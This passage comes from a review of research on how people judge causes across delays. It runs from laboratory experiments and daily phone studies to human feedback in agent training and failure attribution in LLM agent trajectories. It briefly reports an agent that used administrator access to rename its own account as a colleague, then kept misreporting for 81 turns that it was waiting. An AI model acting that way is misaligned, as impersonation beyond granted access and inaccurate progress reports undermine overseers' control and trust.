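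In 2010, by contrast, Greville and Buehner found that more frequent spontaneous flashes lowered ratings of the button but did not make the longer delay any more harmful to those ratings. The researchers point to differences in procedure between the two studies. One may be that a spontaneous flash gives people another outcome to explain, while an intervening event can give them another possible cause of the outcome. A student clicking a button could ignore a stray flash and still have only one visible cause to consider.

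### Choosing the latest candidate

Delays impair judgments of cause more when people have to choose among several visible causes. *Choosing among Causal Agents in a Dynamic Environment* (Young, 2009) reports experiments that used a video game. Players had to protect a distant building from groups of three orcs firing crossbows at it. In each group, one orc's bolts exploded and the other two orcs fired duds, and players had to shoot the orc whose bolts exploded. They could see each bow recoil and hear it click, but they couldn't see the bolts in flight.

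Each orc fired once in every four-second cycle, at a random moment in the first three seconds. The explosion came an average of half a second, one second or two seconds after the guilty orc's shot. The delay was constant in some parts of the game and varied by up to 25% or 50% in either direction in others.

Accuracy fell to about chance or below when the delay was two seconds, and irregular delays improved it. Young had expected players to choose the orc whose shots best predicted whether and when an explosion would follow, which should have made constant delays easier. Greville reports that in some cases with a constant two-second delay, players chose the right orc less than 20% of the time, when guessing would have been right a third of the time. Accuracy was much the same whether half or all of the right orc's bolts exploded.

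Young concluded that players worked backward from each explosion to the orc that had fired most recently, then chose the orc that had most often been the latest. This strategy fails because of the firing schedule, whose timing rules determine how often each orc would be the last to fire before an explosion.

| Delay of the explosion | Guilty orc fired last | Each innocent orc fired last |
|---|---|---|
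| 0.5 seconds | 72% | 14% |
| 1 second | 53% | 23% |
| 2 seconds, constant | 30% | 35% |
| 1 to 3 seconds, all equally likely | 33% | 34% |

A player who picks the orc that most often fired last before an explosion will usually be right when the delay is half a second or a second. When the delay is always two seconds, this method favors the wrong orc, and watching longer makes her more confident in that choice. When delays vary, the orc causing the explosions fires last about as often as the others, because some of its explosions now come soon after its shots. Young proposes that players also consider how close those shots were to the explosions, which would further favor the correct orc.

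In the free-operant experiment by Shanks and Dickinson, people could easily tell a key that took effect after two seconds from one that had no effect. When there were two possible causes on the screen, the same delay made players choose badly. Irregular delays helped these players for a reason that does not apply to a single button, which would explain why irregularity lowers ratings in the single-button task but improves choices between two causes.

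The game itself may have caused some of the players' preference for the latest shot. Its first level had no delays, so players had learned that explosions come at once. The game also had many distractions, since players had to find their way around and choose where to stand. Greville removed most of these in a simpler version, in which pointing hands pressed three buttons and one of the buttons lit a triangle. He kept the game's timing rules and the initial practice without delays.

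His 38 students chose the right button 63% of the time overall. They watched for about sixteen seconds on average, or four cycles, before choosing. Those who watched longer tended to choose better (a correlation of 0.43), and extra time helped at delays of one and two seconds but not at half a second. Greville found no effect of irregularity in this experiment or a follow-up. The advantage of irregular delays in Young's game may therefore not be reliable, but constant delays did not help people choose among candidates in Young's game or Greville's experiments. Most students probably saw too few explosions, about four, to notice a constant interval.

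In a pilot study, Young had hidden snipers shoot at players rarely but do heavy damage. Men's accuracy dropped from 76% to 65% and women's from 78% to 58%, but neither group chose faster. A sound that filled the gap between shot and explosion had little effect, except to raise accuracy by 10% when the average delay stayed the same throughout a level. In earlier work by Young, Rogers and Beckmann, a sound made delayed collisions between two balls look more causal, but viewers had only one possible cause to consider.

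### Working out a structure from timing

The orcs had no effect on one another, so a player who ruled out two of them had identified the cause. Often, though, one event sets off another, which sets off a third. The latest event is then a real cause, but it happened only because of something earlier. To understand such a sequence, people have to work out which events are connected.

People rely heavily on the order of events when they infer causal connections. Bramley and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by Lagnado and Sloman in which people watched a virus spread through a computer network and inferred how the computers were connected. People preferred networks that matched the order in which the computers showed the infection, even when the combinations of infected computers pointed to a different network. In other studies, many people treated the timing of events as evidence even though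 experimenters had told them to ignore it.

Bramley and colleagues studied what people can learn about causes from timing alone. Their participants watched short clips of a device with two possible causes, A and B, and an effect, E. Every part of the device lit up in every clip, so participants had to infer the connections from the order and the intervals, not from how often the parts lit up together. There were seven possible structures. In a chain, for example, A triggers B and B triggers E. In a fork, A triggers B and E separately.

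The order of events can rule out some structures and favor one of the remaining structures over another. If the events occur in the order A, B, E, both the chain and the fork are possible. The chain can produce only that order, but the fork could also have produced A, E, B, or A followed by B and E together. A simple model treats all the orders a structure allows as equally likely, so the probability of this order is 1 under the chain and 1/3 under the fork. If the two structures seemed equally likely beforehand, one clip with this order favors the chain by 3 to 1, and a second makes the odds 9 to 1.

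People's judgments followed a model that uses both the order of events and the intervals between them. The model rules out causal structures that conflict with the order and favors those in which connected events are separated by similar intervals. The learner does not need to know in advance how long any cause takes to produce its effect.

In two further experiments, the order of events could not help participants identify the causes, because a starting event, S, always came first, then A, then B. Participants had to decide whether S triggered A and A triggered B, or whether S triggered both separately. The times in this invented example, in seconds after S, show how the intervals between events can distinguish these two possibilities.

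| Clip | When A occurs | When B occurs if A triggers it | When B occurs if S triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Suppose event A usually occurs two seconds after event S, and event B two seconds after A. If A triggers B, a late A makes B late too, and the gap between them stays at two seconds. If S triggers B directly, B comes four seconds after S regardless of when A occurs. Bramley and colleagues found that people could distinguish the two structures using only the variability of the intervals.

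A regular interval thus helps here, though it did not help Young's players. The participants watched only three events, always in the same order, and were looking for connections. Young's players saw three orcs firing repeatedly, with the next round of shots sometimes starting before the last explosion had come. A person who can isolate one sequence at a time has a much better chance of noticing which gap stays constant.

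In *Learning Hidden Causal Structure from Temporal Data*, Valentin, Bramley and Lucas studied the harder case in which the cause may be hidden. Participants saw only the timing of events, which they could attribute either to a common hidden cause or to connections among the events, including loops. Investigators have to consider a common hidden cause whenever two events keep occurring close together, because neither need have caused the other.

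People can do more when they can set events off themselves. In two experiments by Gong and colleagues (2023), participants could intervene on a causal system whenever they wanted and had to discover its connections. Their accuracy depended on how informative the resulting events were and how complicated they were to interpret. Participants tended to time their interventions so that the resulting events were informative but still easy to untangle. Intervening again too soon can produce more evidence but make it harder to tell which intervention caused which events.

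### Which event caused this outcome

None of these experiments asked people which of two known causes, both present, had produced a particular outcome. Young's players chose an orc after seeing several explosions, and never had to say which shot had caused which explosion. In 2020 Simon Stephan, Ralf Mayrhofer and Michael Waldmann proposed a model for such cases that combines how strong each cause is, when it occurred and how long it usually takes to work.

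The model distinguishes two ways a cause may not have produced the outcome. It may have failed to work on this occasion, which is more likely for a weak cause. Or it may have been preempted, as philosophers call it, meaning that it was capable of producing the outcome but another cause produced it first.

An invented example shows why timing matters. One painkiller works eight times in ten and takes five hours to work, while another works four times in ten and takes one hour. A patient takes the slow drug at noon and the fast one at three, falls asleep, and wakes in the evening without pain. The pain would not have gone away by itself.

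If the fast drug worked, it ended the pain at four, an hour before the slow one could have. The slow drug ended the pain only if it worked and the fast one didn't, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The probability that at least one drug works is 0.88, so the chance that the slow drug ended the pain is 0.48/0.88, or about 55%. If she had taken the fast drug at five instead, the slow one would have acted first, and the probability that it ended the pain would be 0.80/0.88, or about 91%.

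The two cases differ only in when the patient took the fast drug. The general judgment that the slow drug is twice as reliable stays the same, but the judgment about which drug relieved this patient's pain changes a great deal. This change also contradicts the rule of choosing the latest event, because taking the fast drug later makes it a less likely cause. If she had been awake when the pain stopped, she could have identified the cause from the time, since relief at four points to the fast drug and relief at five to the slow one.

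Stephan and his colleagues ran four experiments and reported that people combined strength and timing much as the model does. This suggests that people who know how long each cause takes can do better than choosing the latest event. Schlottmann's results suggest the same, as the older children and adults knew how the toy worked and so passed over the second ball. Young's players, by contrast, had not been told the delay and had to discover it while distracted.

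### Finding the decisive event in a long sequence

Someone investigating an accident, or a machine that fails after fifty steps, has the same problem as Young's players, but with more rival causes and usually only one outcome. None of the experiments here involved a sequence that long, so applying their results to such cases takes some extrapolation. But blaming whatever came last should work less well the more steps there are between the decisive event and the outcome. With two rivals and a two-second delay, blaming the last orc was already wrong more often than right.

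Bramley's participants could learn more from the order of events than an investigator can from a single run, because they could compare several clips of the same three events. In a single run, the investigator can rule out anything that came after the failure, but any earlier step could still be the cause. The last step before the failure may itself have been caused by an earlier one, so the investigator has to ask why it happened as well as whether it caused the failure.

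Regular intervals help people judge a single cause, but they can't help when a sequence has happened only once. An investigator who knows how long each kind of step takes to have an effect can use that knowledge instead, as the patient with two painkillers could. Otherwise, she needs records of similar sequences, in which the same step comes before the same failure by about the same interval, or the chance to run the sequence again. In a second run, she can change one step and wait long enough for its effects to appear before changing another.

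## Studies of causal learning over days and weeks

Someone who suspects that gluten upsets her stomach has many days to compare, but her symptoms may come hours after a meal, and she has to remember what she ate while going about her life. In the experiments described so far, participants experienced delays of only seconds. Benjamin Rottman's laboratory at the University of Pittsburgh has studied causal learning in people's daily lives by sending them one piece of evidence a day on their phones. In such a study, the occasions for learning are far apart, and the effect may also come long after its cause. The laboratory first studied the time between learning occasions alone, then added a delay between cause and effect.

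### One experience a day

In *The Accuracy of Causal Learning over Long Timeframes* (2021), Willett and Rottman compared learning over 24 days with learning over a few minutes. They analyzed data from 413 people, mostly students, who imagined situations such as taking a vitamin at lunch and then learned whether their mood was very good that day. Participants saw the cause and the effect on a phone in the same short session, so there was no real delay between them. Each person learned one relation from one trial a day, and also saw the same 24 trials, with a different story, in quick succession.

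People judged causes almost as accurately from one trial a day as from a rapid series. When the effect occurred on nine of twelve trials with the cause and three of twelve without it (a ΔP of 0.5), ratings on a scale from −1 to 1 averaged about 0.47 after 24 days and 0.45 after the rapid series. At both speeds, people also mistakenly rated the cause as producing the effect when ΔP was zero. In those trials, the effect occurred on ten of sixteen trials with the cause and five of eight without it, and ratings averaged about 0.25 after the daily trials and 0.22 after the rapid ones.

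### A pill now, pain hours later

Zhang and Rottman then tested delays between a cause and its effect. Their 200 participants imagined taking a medicine called Primadine for one health condition and sometimes having arthritis pain, which the medicine might relieve or worsen as a side effect. On each of sixteen days, participants learned on their phones whether they had taken Primadine and, in a separate session, whether they had pain. The second session came immediately after the first for one group and about 3, 9 or 21 hours later for the others. The 21-hour group learned about the medicine in the afternoon and about the pain the next morning.

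In the first session, the participant saw a picture of a scene, such as a beach, found out whether she had taken the medicine, and typed a short story that linked the two. In the second session, she saw another scene and predicted whether she would have pain, without any reminder about the medicine. She then found out whether she had pain and wrote another story.

Some participants had pain on six of the eight days with the medicine and two of the eight without it, a ΔP of 0.5. The others had pain on two of the eight days with it and six of the eight without it, a ΔP of −0.5. Testing both directions mattered because many people expect medicines to help and could give a good answer about a helpful medicine without learning anything. Participants gave stronger judgments when Primadine relieved pain than when it worsened pain.

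Every group learned the direction of the relation, including the group with the 21-hour delay. Zhang and Rottman compared the groups on several measures to see whether longer delays weakened learning. One measure was the difference between how often a participant predicted pain on days with the medicine and on days without it.

| Judgment | p-value, four groups compared | Bayes factor, four groups compared | Bayes factor, steady trend with delay |
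|---|---|---|---|
| Daily predictions, trials 2 to 8 | .146 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| Rating of the medicine, halfway | .603 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Daily predictions, trials 9 to 16 | .006 | 5.18 | 13.98 |
| Rating of the medicine, at the end | .908 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Forecast of pain with and without the medicine, at the end | .518 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| Whether to keep taking the medicine, at the end | .467 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
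| Remembered number of days of each kind, at the end | .085 | 0.41 | 2.07 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if delay had no effect. A small p-value counts against "no effect", but a large one, such as .908, does not establish that there was none. The Bayes factor is the probability of the data if delay matters, divided by their probability if it does not. The later predictions were about five times as probable if delay mattered (a Bayes factor of 5.18), and the final ratings were about 33 times as probable if it did not (0.03). Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should end up about 84% sure that delay affected the later predictions and about 97% sure that it did not affect the final ratings.

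These figures depend on the analysis. To calculate a Bayes factor, researchers must first specify how large an effect they would expect if there were one. When Zhang and Rottman allowed for larger effects, the Bayes factor of 5.18 fell to 3.25 and then to 1.64, which is hardly any evidence. When they used each person's actual average delay and looked for a steady trend, the evidence that delay did not affect the final ratings fell from 33 to 1 to less than 4 to 1. Any effect on those ratings was probably small, though, with an estimated loss of about 0.4 points on a scale from −10 to 10 for a 21-hour delay. For the later predictions, the same delay reduced the gap between days with and without the medicine by about 23 percentage points.

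### Slow learning or a forgotten pill

The weaker predictions may mean that delay slowed learning without lowering its final level, which is possible under the Rescorla-Wagner rule. If so, the loss from delay should be largest partway through, but participants' ratings at the halfway point showed no such loss. Zhang and Rottman add that in conditioning research, delay usually lowers the final level too, so their pattern would be unusual.

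Zhang and Rottman suggest in an earlier conference paper on the experiment that participants with a long delay may have found it harder to recall the medicine when they made a prediction. Suppose a woman knows exactly what Primadine does but misremembers, one day in five, whether she took it. The gap between her predictions for days with and without the medicine shrinks by two fifths, although she understands the medicine as well as before. If she still misremembered after learning whether she had pain, she would also put those days in the wrong row of her contingency table, and a ΔP of 0.5 would look like 0.3. The final ratings show little sign of this second error. Perhaps people recalled the medicine more reliably once they knew whether they had pain and stopped to think about it.

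Participants remembered little about individual days. At the end, they saw pairs of scenes and chose the pair that had belonged to the same day. They were right 51% to 57% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When they had to recall whether a particular day had included the medicine and the pain, they got both right 35% to 43% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The second score may overstate their memory, because someone who knew only that medicine and pain went together could beat chance by answering "both" or "neither". Delay had no significant effect on either score.

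Willett and Rottman's participants also got both facts right only 29% of the time after 24 days. In *Learning about causal relations that change over time*, Rottman and Zhang (2025) again found poor memory for single events, using a causal relation that grew stronger or weaker. When the events came in a rapid series, participants remembered the first and last better than the rest, but this advantage was smaller when the events were spread over a longer period.

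People can therefore judge fairly accurately whether one thing tends to cause another, even after forgetting most of the days they learned it from. This forgetting should make it much harder to judge what caused a particular event. A patient may be right that a medicine tends to worsen her pain but not remember whether she took it before last Tuesday's attack. None of these studies asked participants what had caused the pain on a particular day.

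### Why hours did so little harm

Twenty-one hours is almost 19,000 times as long as the four-second delay that sharply lowered ratings in the key-press tasks. However, participants in the phone task did not have to do most of the work that a delay usually creates.

Primadine was the only candidate cause. Participants could ignore everything else in their lives because they knew it could not affect the imaginary pain. A real patient with a sore back may also have lifted boxes or slept badly, and either could affect the pain.

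Each trial was also marked as a separate episode, with one report about the medicine and one about the pain, so participants had little chance to make the mistakes that lead to attribution shift.

Participants also knew when they would learn the outcome, so the outcome could not seem early or late. Zhang and Rottman had chosen a story in which both short and long delays were plausible, and they thought an immediate effect was the least plausible. Yet the group with no delay did not rate the medicine as a weaker cause than the other groups did. Those participants probably understood that the app, not the drug, determined when they learned the outcome.

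Finally, writing the stories made participants pay attention to each event and gave them something to remember it by. Zhang and Rottman doubt that this inflated the results much, since each story took only 10 to 20 seconds to write and real events are often more striking. Their argument is good for pain but weaker for the pill, because people often take a daily tablet without noticing, and the pill is the event a patient has to remember.

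All four groups had all of these advantages, so the experiment shows that a long delay did little lasting harm to causal judgments when the advantages were combined, but not which of them protected the participants. The effects of the marking and the known time are especially hard to separate because the second session supplied both. An experimenter could separate them by reporting the pain at an unpredictable hour while still stating which dose it belonged to, and could test the effect of the stories by asking only half of the participants to write them. Marking trials may not be enough on its own, since delay still lowered ratings when Mutter and colleagues did so, though their participants had also seen the outcome occur by itself.

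The results also bear on Gallistel and Gibbon's claim that learning depends on the ratio of the delay to the time between outcomes. Outcomes came about once a day in every group, so delays of 3, 9 and 21 hours were about one eighth, three eighths and seven eighths of the interval. If the claim holds for people, learning should have worsened as the delay grew. The later predictions roughly fit this pattern, although the only significant drop between neighboring groups was from 3 to 9 hours. The final ratings do not fit it.

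Everyday learning lacks other help that the phone gave. Zhang and Rottman point out that people often fail to notice that something did not happen, such as a missed dose or an evening without pain, whereas the phone reported every absence. An antidepressant may need several weeks of daily doses to have any effect, so the patient cannot compare days with and without a pill, as participants could with a medicine they took on half the days. Willett and Rottman add that their participants knew from the start which relation to look for. In ordinary life, a person may start searching for causes only after a bad night's sleep.

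### Two medicines at once

A second candidate cause makes learning harder even without a delay, because people have to separate the effects of the two. *Causal Learning with Two Causes over Weeks* (Willett and Rottman, 2020) tested this with two imaginary medicines that could each improve or worsen a symptom such as insomnia. One condition had 24 trials.

| Days with insomnia | Weaker medicine taken | Weaker medicine not taken |
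|---|---|---|
| Stronger medicine taken | 3 of 3 | 6 of 9 |
| Stronger medicine not taken | 3 of 9 | 0 of 3 |
| All days | 6 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

Each row above the bottom one shows that the weaker medicine raised the rate of insomnia by 33 percentage points. The effect is missing from the overall figures in the bottom row, where insomnia came on half the days with the weaker medicine and half the days without it, because the weaker medicine mostly appeared on days without the stronger one. To detect its effect, a person has to compare days that were alike in whether they included the stronger medicine, which researchers call controlling for the stronger medicine.

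Because task order seemed to affect some answers, Willett and Rottman analyzed only the first task that each of the 191 people did, which was one trial a day for 95 of them and a rapid series for 96. Both groups learned about the stronger medicine. The rapid group also controlled for it when they judged the weaker one, but the evidence that the daily group did so was weak. Willett and Rottman concluded that people have difficulty controlling for another cause over weeks, although the difference between the two groups was not reliable.

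The sample was too small to settle whether people control for a stronger cause over weeks. In *Causal learning with two confounded causes over weeks*, Rottman (2025) reports the same experiment and a larger one, in which 398 people learned from one trial a day. The larger experiment found strong evidence on every measure that people do control for the stronger cause.

When judging the weaker medicine, participants did not adjust nearly enough for the stronger one. Rottman measured the shortfall by asking them how many days of each kind they had seen and comparing their answers with the true numbers. They made only 20% to 30% of the adjustment they should have in the daily condition, and about 42% in the rapid series. Judgments of the stronger medicine need no such adjustment, but the measured effect was still only about half of what it should have been at either speed.

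People also made an error that Rottman calls discounting, in which they judge a weak cause by contrast with a strong one. In the first experiment's daily condition, they rated the weaker medicine 0.41 lower, on a scale from −1 to 1, when the stronger one worsened the symptom than when it improved it, although the weaker medicine's own effect was the same in both cases. Someone who takes two medicines with side effects may therefore blame the one with the worse effects and overlook the other.

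Rottman acknowledges that 24 trials may be too few. Barbara Spellman's 1996 study, which inspired the experiments, had 80. But he doubts that the small number of trials explains why people's memories of what they had seen were distorted.

### Several causes and long delays together

A 2025 doctoral dissertation by Yiwen Zhang, which Rottman summarizes, combined the two difficulties. She studied situations with six or nine possible cause-effect relations and delays between causes and effects. People could learn such relations in a rapid series but did much worse over a long period. The relations were strong, and people could detect them without controlling for other causes, so the problem with the two medicines cannot explain the result. Rottman says the exact reasons are not yet known.

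When Derringer and Rottman (2018) had people learn about eight causes at once, participants mostly revised their belief about a cause when it changed and the others stayed the same. If a woman is stressed on both Monday and Tuesday, exercises only on Tuesday, and sleeps better that night, the comparison favors exercise. When the days are presented in a rapid series, Monday is still fresh in mind when Tuesday appears. Over real days, she would have to recall Monday's stress, exercise and sleep. If the effect were delayed, she would also have to work out which day's stress and exercise affected which night's sleep. Nobody has yet tested whether people learn this way over weeks.

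Zhang's design differed from the single-medicine experiment in the number of relations and in other ways, so it does not show how much of the impairment came from the delays. An experimenter could find out by giving people the same nine relations over the same number of days, reporting the effects immediately to one group and hours later to another.

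## Studies of people crediting or blaming the steps of AI agents

An AI agent is a program that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as winning a game or repairing software. Some people train an agent live, rewarding or punishing it while it acts. Others read the record of a failed run, called a trajectory, to find the step that caused the failure. Both groups have to connect an outcome with an earlier action, as the students with the triangle did. But the researchers who study them mostly want to improve agents or fault-finding tools, and have rarely asked how a delay changes people's judgments.

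### Rewarding an agent while it acts

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a training method in which a person watches an agent on a screen and presses one key to approve of what it does and another to disapprove. The agent learns to predict these reactions and takes the action with the highest predicted approval. In Tetris, the agent acted less than once a second, so trainers could react to each move. In Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it can climb out, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds and had taken several more steps by the time a trainer pressed a key.

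The program therefore has to estimate which step the trainer meant. Knox and Stone assumed that each key press referred to a single step, and described the trainer's reaction delay with a probability density f(x), where x is the time before the press. The credit for a step is the probability that the trainer was reacting to it. For a step that began b seconds before the press and ended a seconds before it, this is the area under the curve between those times:

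credit = ∫ₐᵇ f(x) dx

In the Mountain Car experiment, all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds were treated as equally likely. Longer delays were ruled out, and so were shorter ones, because people cannot respond in less than about 0.2 seconds. If a trainer pressed the key just as a step ended, the press was therefore treated as a response to something that happened 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

| Step | Time before the press | Part between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds | Credit |
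|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0 to 0.15 seconds | none | 0% |
| One before | 0.15 to 0.30 seconds | 0.10 seconds | 25% |
| Two before | 0.30 to 0.45 seconds | 0.15 seconds | 37.5% |
| Three before | 0.45 to 0.60 seconds | 0.15 seconds | 37.5% |

The program combines the three credited steps in these proportions, predicts the reward for the combination, and corrects its model by a fraction of the prediction error. The latest step gets no credit, although Young's players would have blamed that step for an explosion.

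TAMER's calculation resembles Gong's formula for sharing credit, but here the person causes the delay and the program assigns the credit. TAMER also has no base rate. It assumes that every press is a response to some recent step, so the credits always add up to 100%.

Nineteen people trained Mountain Car agents with TAMER. Over the first five attempts at the hill, their agents did better on average than a program that learned without a trainer, which Knox and Stone had tuned to do well over twenty attempts. After that, the two did about equally well. Knox and Stone did not compare TAMER with a version that credited each reward only to the latest step, so the experiment does not show how much spreading credit helped.

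Later systems have kept the idea but changed the assumed delays. *Deep TAMER* (2017), which used a neural network to learn the video game Bowling, compared two distributions. One made every delay from 0.28 to 4 seconds equally likely, giving less than a fifth of the credit to steps in the last second. The other, a gamma distribution with a peak well under a second, gave those steps most of the credit. After 15 minutes of training, six of nine trainers had agents that played better than they did. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), a simpler version of TAMER applies each reward to the step two back. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024), which used spoken feedback, still divided each reward among recent steps with a gamma distribution. The method works only as well as the assumed distribution matches the trainer's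 actual delays. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) points out that many steps can pass before the feedback arrives if the agent acts quickly.

All these systems correct for the time a trainer takes to react, but they do not help her judge an action whose consequences come later. Knox and Stone assumed that an attentive trainer considers an action's long-term effects and responds to it at once. In Mountain Car, for example, she has to approve when the car rolls away from the goal to gather speed. If she rewards only immediate progress, she will teach the agent the wrong habit, because a TAMER agent chooses the action with the highest predicted immediate reward and does not plan for later rewards.

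Knox and Stone left tasks with delayed results to future work. The laboratory findings on delay should be most relevant to such tasks, since the trainer would have to connect a result with an action taken several seconds earlier while the agent kept acting. At Mountain Car's speed, the agent would take about 27 steps during a four-second delay.

### Reading a record after the failure

Someone reading an agent's trajectory can scroll back, so they do not need to notice an action as it happens or remember it. They can also read in a minute what took the agent an hour. The time between an error and its consequence should therefore matter less to them than to a live trainer, but the trajectory still includes all the steps in between.

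*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some files. Logged in as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and waited for an answer. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting. Someone reading the log backward from the end would pass dozens of harmless reports before reaching the mistake.

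Long gaps between an agent's error and its first visible sign are common. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed attempts by language-model agents at command-line tasks. Half of the runs had gone wrong by step 7, but half showed no outward sign of it until around step 16. For agents that operate ordinary computer applications, *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reports a median of 17 steps between the root cause and the first explicit error. In 60% of the runs with an explicit error, it first appeared at the final step.

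The gap was longer still in the 1,140 failed runs in *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The root cause came a median of 48 steps before the end, and more than a quarter of runs continued for over 100 steps after it. The median is measured to the end of the run, not to the first sign of trouble, so it is not directly comparable with the other two figures. The amount of work in a "step" can also vary between systems.

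### How people find the decisive error

Most of this research follows the definition in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which calls a mistake decisive if correcting it, and then continuing correctly, would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. Identifying the decisive mistake is a single-case attribution, but annotators normally do it by reading and reasoning, without correcting the step and rerunning the agent.

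The Who&When data set contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents answering questions that required web searches and similar work. Three experts divided the runs among themselves. For each run, they named the responsible agent and the decisive step, explained the mistake, and noted whether they were unsure. They had to visit the websites an agent had used to find out whether it had missed information or the information was not there. The work took them about 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and discussed these until everyone agreed.

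Longer records take more time to annotate. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had annotators mark every error in 148 runs. They found 841, more than five per run. Marking one run took 30 to 40 minutes, and four rounds of checking brought the total to about two hours. The checkers changed only 5% to 6% of the entries they reviewed, which Deshpande and colleagues take as a sign of high agreement. But checkers who see the first annotator's answer may accept labels they would not have chosen themselves.

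Zhang, Feng and colleagues measured agreement more directly. Twenty-two graduate students in computer science labeled the LongRCA runs, and 294 of the runs were labeled independently by more than one person. Pairs of annotators chose the same responsible role 66% of the time but exactly the same step only 40% of the time. The runs had a median length of 145 steps, so guessing would almost never produce a match, and the agreement was clearly not due to chance. But 38% of the pairs chose steps more than 20 apart. These pairs made up most of the disagreements, and their annotators had probably settled on different errors.

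Zhao and colleagues report much higher agreement on their command-line runs. Two people labeled each failed run, and their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 for the main labels. But both people started from the same draft by a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, which may have drawn them to the same answers. The runs were also much shorter, averaging about 42 steps against 156 in LongRCA. The LongRCA annotators saw factual summaries from a model but no suggestions about the cause, while annotators in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) saw three models' guesses before choosing. Labels made after seeing a suggestion show what people will accept, not necessarily what they would find alone.

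Agreement does not guarantee that a label is right, and later researchers have questioned some of the Who&When labels. *DoVer* (2025) attributes much of the mismatch between models and these labels to uncertainty in the labels. In some runs, the agents tried several strategies in turn, so more than one step was a defensible answer. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) discusses a run labeled at step 4, where an agent opened a page of search results but extracted nothing from it. The agent could still have recovered, and its repeated failure to change course at steps 11 and 15 did more damage.

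Wang and colleagues found the opposite pattern more often. They had a language model trace each failure to the first point where something went wrong, and in 37 of 88 Who&When runs this point came before the step the experts had chosen. The first error may not be the decisive one, so the two answers can differ without either being wrong. No person reviewed the full runs, as the experts had, to check the model's choices.

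With a simple text search, the same researchers also found a cause that the labels were not designed to capture. In 26 of the 58 runs from the one hand-built system in Who&When, a content filter at the model's provider had shut down the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. In most of these runs, the experts had blamed another agent. They may have been right that the run was already failing, but the instructions asked them for an agent and a step, so they could not easily blame the surrounding software, much as the children in the marble experiment could not name a third cause.

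In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), annotators mark each action as correct or incorrect instead of choosing a single step. They don't have to choose between several real mistakes, but their labels don't show which mistake caused the failure.

### How automated methods compare

Zhang, Yin and colleagues also tested whether a language model could do the experts' job. They tried three methods, mainly with GPT-4o: reading the whole record at once, reading it step by step until the model found a mistake, and repeatedly deciding which half contained the mistake. Reading everything at once was best for finding the responsible agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Reading step by step was best for finding the exact step, with 14.2% accuracy, but random guessing would have been right about 12% of the time, averaged the same way. The accuracy of all three methods fell to almost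 zero on records of 93 to 130 steps.

Newer models do better on Who&When but still perform poorly on long runs. Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested five existing methods with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The methods located the exact step in 30% to 36% of Who&When runs but only 3% to 13% of LongRCA runs. The researchers' own method collects suspicious steps, then checks whether each error was already present in an earlier instruction. It found the exact step in 24% of LongRCA runs. The two collections also differ in their tasks, so the gap in accuracy between them cannot be attributed to length alone.

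The human agreement figure of 40% is only a rough comparison, because the students had to match each other, while the model had to match a final label that experts had reviewed. TRAIL was also hard for models, partly because they had to name each error's type as well as its location. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both right for 11% of errors.

A high score can also mislead. Who&When Pro, another collection, provides many examples with known causes by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the run only if it then fails. *ReCast* (2026) counts 12,326 such runs. This method gives stronger evidence of what caused the failure than reading does, since the same run succeeded without the error. But inserting an error can leave traces. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple program that used only the words of one step at a time. It picked out the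 inserted error in all 311 runs of one system and 95% of the runs of another.

In the first of these systems, the agent's written reasoning also stopped at the error. Models that Xu and Gao trained on the labels scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps. On another collection that mixed inserted errors with natural ones, a word-counting program scored higher than GPT-4.1 on the inserted errors (66% to 48%) but lower on the natural ones (20% to 55%).

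A judge can also sometimes find the error from its position alone. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a program that always names the last step, or on other collections always the first, is a strong competitor on every collection tested. In one pool of failures, mostly by small models, the decisive step came on average 98% of the way through the run, so someone who always blamed the latest step would seem very accurate there. The same habit would usually fail on the LongRCA runs.

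### Which laboratory findings might apply

No published study appears to have varied the lag between an error and the visible failure to see how it affects human raters. The studies above measured the lag in the runs they had collected, and longer runs differ from shorter ones in many other ways. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* varies the distance from the root cause from 0 to 25 steps, but its subjects are AI agents that take over an unfinished task and have to notice what went wrong. The number of usable cases also falls from 602 to 231 as the distance grows. It is therefore untested whether the laboratory findings on delay apply to people who review agents, and the case for applying each finding has to rest on how similar the two tasks are.

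The best candidate for an effect of delay here is the interference from intervening events that Lagnado and Speekenbrink found, because a long trajectory is full of such events and scrolling back does not remove them. The students may have disagreed about the LongRCA runs because the extra steps supplied plausible rival causes, but the runs also contained several mistakes, which might have produced the same disagreements with no lag.

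People's preference for the latest event as the cause might also carry over to AI agents, especially when a reader starts at the failure and works backwards. The existing labels can't show this because annotators were told to look for the earliest decisive error. The experts who labeled Who&When may have overcome such a preference, or never had it. Nobody has tested ordinary users who, without such instructions, glance at the last few steps before complaining about an agent.

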